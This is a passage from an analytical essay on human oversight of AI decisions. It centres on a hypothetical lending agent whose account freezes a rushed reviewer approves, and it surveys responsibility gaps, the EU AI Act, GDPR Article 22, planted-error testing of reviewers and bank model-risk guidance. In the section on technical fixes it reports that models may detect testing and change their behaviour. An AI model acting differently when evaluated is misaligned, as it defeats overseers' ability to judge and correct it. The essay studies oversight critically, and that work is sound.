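Complaints are different because, even if the reviewer somehow kept catching a third of the errors, wrongful actions would rise from 1,000 to 100,000 a year, and each affected borrower might need a person to look at the case. The Stanford essay emphasises that patients denied by Cigna received a vaguely worded letter and faced an appeal process that required additional review before they could dispute the decision. The hundredfold test is therefore most useful for appeals and corrections, which an organisation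 can neglect without slowing its approvals.

### Whether overseers must be able to evaluate

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight depends on overseers' ability to independently evaluate what they oversee, which becomes harder as a system's capabilities exceed theirs. The idea comes from a companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applied it to hypothetical superintelligent AI and found structural failures on four of six governance dimensions.

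Rost rated six existing arrangements on the same six dimensions to find out whether the strain is already visible. The dimensions are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or stop the system), non-domination (whether affected people can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether the lowest effective level of authority decides) and resilience. Each of the 36 ratings was strong, adequate, strained or failing.

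Rost ordered the arrangements by how far the AI's capabilities exceed those of its overseers. US courts' use of sentencing software received three strained or failing ratings out of six. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices received one, the EU's AI Act three, the UK's AI Security Institute four, and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies six. The remaining arrangement, international nuclear inspection, served only as an analogy.

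This is weak evidence, as Rost largely acknowledges. He designed the framework and made all the ratings himself. Voluntary commitments also have the weakest institutional design of the group, so the ratings can't separate the effect of capable AI from the effect of weak institutions. Without those commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4.

The sentencing and FDA cases also support the governance argument better than they support Rost's claim about capability. Rost expects legitimacy and non-domination to suffer most from a capability gap, because they require people to follow the reasoning behind a decision. Yet both are already strained for the sentencing software he discusses, a fairly simple statistical model that predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do. The obstacle there is trade secrecy, which a court or legislature could remove. The FDA, which can recall products,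 has the fewest problems, even though it regulates more sophisticated systems.

Rost also observes that a regulator can shut down a system without understanding how it works, but the loan reviewer has to know which proposals to reject.

### If the problem is technical

Some would say the loan reviewer mainly needs better tools. Suppose software placed the decisive records beside each proposal and cut a proper review from ten minutes to 90 seconds. One person could then check all 300 proposals in seven and a half hours, with no change to the lender's quota, its staffing or the law.

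Other AI systems might do part of the checking. In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that an AI powerful enough to make consequential decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them.

The technical view is also right that if nobody knows how to evaluate a system, making someone else responsible won't teach them how. Rost cites evidence that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. An evaluator with full access to such a model may still be unable to predict its behaviour in ordinary use. In such cases, research on evaluation seems more urgent than a new division of liability.

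But managers decide how to use the time that better tools save. If the reviewer finishes early, the manager might double the quota to 600, which leaves 48 seconds for a review that takes 90. A lender that bears little of the harm from wrongful freezes also has little reason to buy the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that better AI techniques are enough to fix problems of human responsibility "technical solutionism", and they object that it ignores the psychological, social and political sides of using AI. Even if reviewers lack only better tools, someone has to pay for them and keep the quota low enough for reviewers to use them.

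### If the problem is diligence

Diligence would have been enough in *Mata*, where the lawyers could easily have looked up the citations. Those who put the responsibility on individuals can also argue that bad processes rarely improve unless someone inside the organisation objects. An approver who feels personally responsible has more reason to object.

One of the four responsibility gaps Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe arises when people who design, control or use AI are not aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent harm. Telling approvers that everything is the organisation's fault could make this gap worse.

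For the loan reviewer, however, careful checking catches fewer errors than skimming. A reviewer who spends the full ten minutes on each proposal gets through 48 a day. At a 2% error rate, about one of those is wrong, so even a reviewer who never misses an error would catch one a day, compared with two from skimming all 300. The other 252 proposals would go through unread or join a backlog, which would reach 63,000 in a year.

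A growing backlog might still help by showing the lender that it has too few reviewers. But it would help only if the lender then hired more people or slowed down the agent, and the lender could instead replace the reviewer with someone faster.

### If there is no special gap

People often rely on experts they can't check, as when patients trust surgeons or judges trust DNA analysts. The philosopher John Hardwig defended this reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), arguing that people can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert does. He also argued that laypeople who insist on judging for themselves may be less rational than those who defer. Scientists depend on one another in the same way, because no single researcher can verify all the work in a large experiment.

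If that is right, an approver may not need to be able to evaluate each recommendation. Good evidence that the system is reliable could be enough, and insisting on a human check could even do harm if the human is worse at the task than the system.

The study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in *Science* in October, gives this view some support. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians identified it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

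*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, explains how the simulation works. The participant, a doctor or an AI system, starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the case file reveals only the findings the participant requests, and makes up realistic results for tests the original case did not include. Another language model grades the final diagnosis, which counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the actual diagnosis. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the AI grader on five.

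Suppose 83% and 36% applied to the same 100 patients, and the system's mistakes were independent of the doctor's. Only the system would be right for 53 patients, and only the doctor for 6. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would therefore help 6 patients and harm 53. If the mistakes were not independent, those numbers could change, but the system would still be right for 47 more patients than the doctor.

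*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the earlier version of this comparison because it tested only 21 generalists and denied them textbooks and colleagues. The new results partly address this, since access to references narrowed a 61-point gap by 14 points. But the doctors still worked alone, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) noted that they were not specialists collaborating on hard cases. The simulation also did not measure outcomes for real patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston.

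More importantly for approvals, the study measured how well doctors find a diagnosis, not how well they check one they are given. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still know which test would confirm it. The results therefore show that an approver may be much worse than the system at the original task. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the approver is also unable to check the system's answers.

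### What a record cannot show

A good record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a system gets through 304 cases without a particular dangerous error, the true rate of that error could still be about 1%. With no failures in *n* independent cases, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*. To show that its agent makes some disastrous error less than once in 100,000 proposals, the lender would have to check about 300,000 proposals without finding one, which would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

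The record can also become outdated. A recession may change which borrowers fall behind and why, and a developer can replace the model behind the agent overnight. Human experts can become outdated too, but they rarely all change at once.

A record also cannot settle what the system should aim for. EconoTimes reported that a cheaper configuration of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. A hospital would have to decide whether the savings justify about two more missed diagnoses in every hundred such cases. The lender must likewise decide how many wrongful freezes to accept to prevent one default. Santoro argues that many troubling outcomes occur when a system is working as designed, and a record of how often it met its target would not reveal these.

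Marwala concedes that institutions were opaque long before AI, but thinks people can question and appeal a flawed human judgement more easily than an algorithm that handles millions of decisions a day. This isn't always true, since a patient may find it hard to challenge a surgeon, and a regulator can test an algorithm thousands of times. But the experts in Hardwig's argument usually have colleagues who can criticise them and professional bodies that can discipline them, while a lender's agent has such checks only if someone sets them up.

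The appeal to expertise partly weakens the governance argument, because an approver doesn't always need to be able to check each output. An approver who relies on a well-audited system can give a regulator a good justification. But someone still has to compile the record, notice when it is out of date and defend the choices the record can't settle. The loan reviewer can't do any of this, so the argument leaves the work to the lender or to someone outside it.

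### Whether anyone deserves blame

Philosophers have mostly debated a different gap. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that machines which learn from their environment may behave in ways nobody can predict or control. Nobody would then be responsible for some of what these machines do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise this as a dilemma in which society must either give up such machines or give up holding people responsible for what the machines do.

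The accountability gap is different because someone does have to answer. Both can happen at once if the manager questions a reviewer about an error that nobody could have foreseen.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table applies their definitions to lending.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm | Despite careful testing, the agent freezes accounts because of an unforeseeable interaction between two systems |
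| Moral accountability | A person's ability to explain their reasons and actions to others | The reviewer cannot tell a borrower why the agent rated her as risky |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its actions to a public forum | A state-owned lender cannot explain its freezes to legislators because a vendor controls the system |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The manager looks at queue lengths and never asks about wrongful freezes |

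They also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps before AI did. The loan reviewer's difficulty is closest to the gap in moral accountability. A better explanation from the agent might narrow that gap, but it would not make the manager care about wrongful freezes.

Others doubt that there is a gap at all. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, including answering for conduct as well as deserving blame, and that people can adapt these practices to new technology. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) defends a similar conclusion, arguing that even sophisticated AI systems are not fitting targets for attitudes such as anger and so do not undermine the way people hold one another responsible. An article on AIhub adds that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature"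 draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and chose to deploy it.

John Danaher accepts that gaps can occur. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), he described cases where people want to punish someone but no one deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, suggest that this desire could encourage scapegoating, which puts whoever signed the decision at risk. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argued that some gaps may be welcome, because handing a choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it when every option involves a serious moral loss. This might apply to allocating scarce organs, but hardly to freezing bank accounts, where the lender can avoid many of the wrongs by checking more carefully.

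Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes a position between these. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted, but she is still responsible because she was careless. Königs concludes that gaps can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and that those who worry about gaps have not specified when this happens.

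Königs also argues that such gaps, if they exist, would not matter much. They need not encourage harmful behaviour, because if careless people remain blameworthy, everyone still has a reason to take care. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This seems to be mainly a dispute about words, since Königs writes in a footnote that if the definition of a gap implies a problem, he would say that there are no gaps.

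His example of the engineer fits the lender. Although the lender can't predict which freezes will be wrong, it can predict that a reviewer with 96 seconds per file will miss many of the wrong ones. If it goes ahead anyway, it is careless, and the agent's autonomy doesn't excuse the lender. A real culpability gap would require a lender that tested the agent, hired enough reviewers, audited the results and still caused a harm that nobody could have foreseen.

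*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* explores whether people can voluntarily take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act. An approver's signature could be such an act if the approver signs freely and understands what signing means. The signature might then create a duty to explain the freeze to the borrower, but the reviewer would still need the lender's help to find out the reason for it.

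## The case for equipping the person who signs

One response to the accountability gap is to keep the approver and equip that person to check the decisions they approve. Its supporters want every decision that could seriously harm someone to have a named, competent person who answers for it and has real power to refuse it.

Suppose the agent proposes to freeze an account after three missed payments. The borrower tried to pay, but the lender's system rejected her transfers after she changed banks. The agent may be right about most such accounts, but that doesn't help her. She needs someone to listen to her explanation, decide whether it changes the case, give her reasons for the decision and lift the freeze if she is right.

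This view doesn't require people to be more accurate than AI systems on average. Sterz and colleagues list several hopes for human oversight, including that people may judge unusual cases better and take more account of social norms. They describe the evidence on oversight as mixed.

The argument supports a hearing more directly than a signature. The loan reviewer approves freezes before the borrowers know about them, and so hears from none of them. If one in twenty borrowers later asked for a hearing, the lender would have 15 a day, which one person could hold in five hours at 20 minutes each. But borrowers who don't know they can object would get no hearing, and those who do get one would already have lost access to their accounts. Supporters therefore have reason to want both a check before the freeze and a hearing after it.

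### What the AI Act requires

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act splits the job of equipping the approver between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. High-risk systems include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation. The lending agent deals with existing loans, but it rates how likely borrowers are to repay, so it would probably count as high-risk if the lender operated in the EU.

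The developer's duties are in Article 14. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions. The agent's developer could publish error rates for different kinds of account and flag days with an unusual number of freezes.
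2. Remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about the bias and still be subject to it.
3. Interpret the output correctly. The agent would have to show which records led it to propose a freeze.
4. Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The reviewer would need a way to reject a proposal and to lift a freeze already in place.
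5. Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

The developer can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

Article 26(2), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support, which the article doesn't define. For the lender, competence would mean knowing enough about loans to recognise a bad freeze, training would cover how this agent tends to go wrong, and authority would mean that the reviewer's rejections stand.

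Neither article mentions time. A court could treat time as part of "necessary support", but Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The developer's instructions for use might also limit workload, because deployers must follow them. If those instructions allowed no more than 48 files per reviewer per day, the lender would have to comply. But a developer that sells its agent as a way to save on staff has little reason to include such a limit.

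The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Lawmakers chose not to set similar minimums for lending.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

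None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

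Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that starts using the agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years, depending largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

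### When a person counts as having decided

Data protection law restricts decisions that no person really makes. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender relying on contract or consent must still let the borrower obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

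The leading case is the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

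The court held that producing the score was itself a decision, because a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was insufficient. Otherwise companies could get around Article 22, since SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, having decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score because it generally lacked the information. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The court relied on the German court's description of how much weight lenders gave the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the ruling may not cover scores that lenders genuinely weigh against other evidence.

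The court did not have to decide how much review the bank's own decision would need to count as a human one. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 partly answer that question. They call for a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a separate Digital Omnibus on data protection. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

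The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify. It also allows companies to automate most significant decisions fully, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

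California's privacy regulator defined human involvement more precisely in rules it adopted in 2025. The person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these conditions is not met, the rules on automated decision-making technology apply to significant decisions, including lending decisions. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Many loan files fall outside the rules because California's privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, but the definition is still a useful test.

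These laws create different incentives. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the GDPR and the UK and California rules, the provisions on automated decisions don't apply when a human is involved, so a company can avoid complying with them by claiming that a person decided.

### Which tests the loan reviewer would fail

The table assumes that each law applied to the lender.

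| Test | Would the reviewer's job pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: interpret the output | Probably not | The agent's guess about gender is not in the account file |
| AI Act, Article 14: override the output | Yes, for a single proposal | A rejection prevents the freeze |
| AI Act, Article 26(2): competence and training | Unclear | It depends on whom the lender hires and what it teaches them |
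| AI Act, Article 26(2): authority | Yes, if rejections stand | The reviewer can refuse any proposal |
| AI Act, Article 26(2): support | Probably not | A ten-minute review gets 96 seconds |
| GDPR, Article 22: a decision not based solely on automation | Probably not | The reviewer can't consider all the relevant data |
| UK: meaningful human involvement | Doubtful | The reviewer stops some errors, but profiling produces nearly every outcome |
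| California: know, analyse and have authority | No | The reviewer has authority but no time to analyse other relevant information |

California's test gives the clearest result because it describes what the person must do with each decision. The result under the AI Act is less certain because it depends on what "support" means.

The SCHUFA judgment might also apply to the lender. At the illustrative rates, the reviewer approves about 298 of the 300 proposals, which looks like "almost all cases". But a perfect reviewer would approve 294, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that the agent is really deciding. The lender also runs its own agent, so the court's worry that the bank could not explain another company's score applies less here.

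A sensible reviewer with eight hours for 300 files might spend ten minutes on each of the 20 that look most doubtful and one minute on each of the other 280, rather than 96 seconds on every file. The lender could then fairly say that a person had decided those 20 cases. The borrowers in the other 280 should get the protections that apply to automated decisions, because the lender could not fairly say that a person had decided their cases.

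### Redesigning the job

If the reviewer fails because of how the lender and the developer set up the work, they could set it up differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sets out a programme for doing this. It argues that developers and deployers leave nearly all the work of oversight to users, and that doing this work weakens the skills it requires.

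They add a possible feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve their actions. A tired reviewer approves proposals that read smoothly. If the developer treats those approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. At the lender, four wrong proposals among the day's 298 approvals would enter the training data as correct. The share is small, but these are the errors that looked convincing enough to get past the reviewer.

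Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add friction at important moments. The software could make the reviewer record a view before seeing the agent's proposal, or ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. It could also require explicit verification before a consequential action, and offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. They also want developers to save the reviewer's attention for matters that need judgement. For example, software could confirm that the payment dates in a proposal match the ledger, and group related actions for review.

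Some of these measures conflict with the lender's quota. A reviewer who must form an independent view has to read each file properly, and can get through only 48 a day. Reviewing related cases together might reveal that the agent treats similar borrowers differently. But Cigna's doctors also worked in batches, so a screen that groups cases could just as easily speed up careless approval.

Organisations would have to change the job as well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks and an end to targets that reward volume. The person who approves an output should not benefit from approving it. At the lender, this would rule out a bonus for clearing the queue.

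To counter the loss of skill, staff would regularly do the underlying task without AI. Suppose the lender's reviewers spent one day in five deciding accounts by hand. They would have four-fifths of their time left for proposals, so the lender would need about eight reviewers instead of six or seven. The actual increase would be smaller, since reviewers would also get through some accounts on the unassisted day. The lender would keep people who know what a reasonable freeze looks like. Mitchell and colleagues also want staff trained in when to distrust fluent output and how to notice their own fatigue.

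The paper draws most of these measures from earlier research and doesn't test them together. It also acknowledges early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often across many steps. The difference is real, but their evidence of mental decline includes self-reports and a study of brain connectivity during essay writing, both very different from loan review. They argue more convincingly that better tools won't be enough, because explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no interface can fix a shift that is too long.

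### Whether the rules encourage rubber-stamping

Critics object that requiring a human encourages companies to add a signature and change nothing else. Sterz and colleagues report the concern that oversight may only legitimise imperfect systems. The loan reviewer seems a good example, since the lender can point to a person who looks at every freeze.

Supporters reply that a nominal review doesn't satisfy the rules. Under the 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement." California's definition excludes a reviewer who only clicks "approve", and the AI Act requires the person to have competence and authority. On this reading, the lender's arrangement breaks the rules, and the remedy is to enforce them.

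The reply is correct about what the rules say, but enforcement can be slow. OQ complained in October 2018 to Hesse's data protection authority, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. The EU court ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained, and the case then had to go back to the German court. OQ also knew she had a score to complain about, but a borrower whose account a reviewer froze after 96 seconds would probably assume that someone had considered her case.

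### How a regulator could tell

In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies how companies should provide this oversight or how anyone will enforce it. This is partly unfair, because the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for choosing the person and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26. But regulators still need a way to tell whether a review is real or only looks real.

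*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations. The lender would do well on a checklist because it could show a job description, a training course and a button for rejecting proposals.

Comparing the workload with the time available would reveal more. A regulator could time experienced loan officers as they properly review a sample of files, then compare those times with the lender's records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, or fails to rise when cases get more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

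Reviewers can game measures of review time by leaving a file open for ten minutes. They might also hand the checking to another AI system. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to grade them.

The lender could test the review itself by planting five wrong proposals a day for 20 days and counting how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer caught 33 of the 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 24% and 42%. That range would be narrow enough to disprove a claim that human review catches nine errors in ten. The lender already knows which errors it planted, so nobody has to re-examine thousands of files to find out how many the reviewer missed, as they would with the agent's real mistakes.

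The lender would have to cancel any planted freeze before it reached a borrower. The test also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and nobody can plant a gender disparity in a single file. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge staff performance. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking only for results across the whole team.

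The Digital Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which the European Commission must issue guidelines. If the Commission tells deployers to measure how long a proper review takes and to staff for it, the lender would have to hire more reviewers. If the Commission leaves "necessary support" undefined, the lender could argue that a training course and a help desk are enough.

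## The case for making the organisation answer

A lender could test its reviewer with planted errors before it starts using the agent, and drop the plan if the reviewer misses too many. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that public bodies should have to produce such evidence in advance. On this view, an organisation must show that its review process works before it asks anyone to sign.

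### Two flaws in 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that set out how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk-assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

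The first flaw Green finds is that the policies assume an ability most people lack. He cites studies in which people rejected accurate recommendations and accepted inaccurate ones. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did depart from algorithmic advice, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. One evaluation, however, found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. This evidence also predates today's AI agents.

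The second flaw is that a human check makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts blame to people lower in the organisation. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, although he accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. The officers seem more blameworthy than the loan reviewer, because they had time to look for other evidence.

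Green also criticises a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to change some, the court needed evidence that it changes them for the better.

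### Proof before use

In the first of the two stages Green proposes, an agency must justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm for a high-stakes purpose. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency assesses how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, it can run largely alone, and too much human involvement could make its decisions worse. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no role in a decision that needs much discretion. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency adds the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

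If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must test the combination. Green recommends laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring after launch. The agency has to prove that human oversight works, because the default assumption is that it doesn't.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm until it gets approval. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a local model, where city departments have needed city council approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

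The lender could run the first stage with little staff time. Experienced loan officers who spent ten minutes working out the right decision on each of 1,000 old accounts would need 167 hours, or about a month of one person's time. The lender would then compare three sets of decisions on those accounts: the agent's alone, those of staff working without the agent, and those of reviewers who get 96 seconds for each of the agent's proposals. At a 2% error rate, the agent would get only about 20 accounts wrong. If the reviewers caught seven of those, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%, so the lender would need to plant more errors to get a useful estimate.

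### If review is slow or the reviewing body lacks expertise

Green suggests that state and federal agencies use a process like notice-and-comment, in which an American agency publishes a proposed rule and responds to the public's comments. This can be very slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation was 200 pages long.

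Whether delay does harm depends on what the system would replace. The lender's arrangement lets about 1,000 wrong actions through each year. If its old manual process produced 1,500, waiting six months for approval would expose borrowers to another 250 wrong actions. If it produced 500, the same wait would spare them 250. The lender doesn't know which is true until it runs the test, so the strongest objection is to a slow approval process, not to the month of testing.

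The organisation can also spread the cost of a review over many decisions, because it tests a system once rather than at every use. Updates make this harder, since a developer may change the model behind an agent several times a year and a full review each time would be unworkable. Caputo, who writes about US federal agencies, proposes that only a "material" change should trigger a new process. A change could be material if it shifts outcomes, alters the factors that drive them, affects some groups differently or replaces the system's basic architecture. The agency would set some of the thresholds in advance, then give notice and explain the expected effects.

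A city council might also lack the expertise to judge the evidence, a problem even the US Supreme Court has had. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying of a technical case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A council that deferred in the same way would add delay without adding scrutiny.

But some of what a council has to decide isn't technical. If the lender were a public body, it could tell the council that its reviewers had caught 33 of 100 planted errors and that about 1,000 borrowers a year would suffer a wrongful action. Councillors could judge whether that is acceptable, but they would find it hard to tell whether the lender had chosen easy errors to plant, so someone with technical skill has to check the test itself. Whether organisations have enough such people is a separate question.

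A private lender does not answer to a council, so Green's second stage has no obvious counterpart in private lending. Bank supervisors have developed a different way to make an organisation test its own systems.

### Effective challenge

Two American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It defines models as methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence.

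Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely a car-loan applicant is to default within a year. The developers write down its purpose, check their data and test the model. A validator then reviews it. She did not build it, will not use it, and has no stake in whether it passes.

She starts with the design and notices that all the data come from five years of low unemployment, so the model may underestimate defaults in a recession. Next she compares its predictions with what happened to 10,000 borrowers whose records the developers had not used. The model predicted that 3% of them, or 300, would default, but 420 did. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35. The bank had decided in advance to tolerate a 10% deviation, so the developers must recalibrate the model. Her check can't cover the applicants the bank refused, because nobody knows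 whether they would have repaid.

Under SR 11-7, banks were to review each model at least once a year after launch and to verify any use beyond its original scope. If the bank began using the car-loan model for small businesses, the validator would have to look at it again. The bank's internal auditors would check whether the whole process worked, and its board would be responsible for keeping the risk within limits.

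Each of the three conditions matters. If the validator's bonus depends on the number of loans, she has a reason to overlook the extra 120 defaults. If she doesn't know statistics, she may put them down to chance. And if the head of lending can ignore her report, her finding changes nothing.

The loan reviewer has little of any of these. The quota rewards speed, 96 seconds is too little time to use whatever competence the reviewer has, and a rejection affects only one account. A validator doesn't have to check 300 proposals a day, and by comparing thousands of accounts she could find the gender disparity that can't be seen in any single file. But she would have to test the reviewer and the agent together, because the model could be accurate without the reviewer's signature adding anything.

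### The guidance that replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge, which they now say requires expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. They dropped the annual review, and they accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with extra controls. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

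It is not enforceable. The regulators say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although a footnote preserves their power to act against legal violations and unsafe practices caused by poor management of model risk.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender were a large American bank, the guidance would cover its car-loan model but not the agent that proposes to freeze accounts. The bank is still supposed to work out suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. Stanley (2026) makes the same point in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. But without a common standard, each bank decides for itself what counts as a proper challenge to an agent.

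In its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said the regulators planned to ask "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is not clear whether they have done so.

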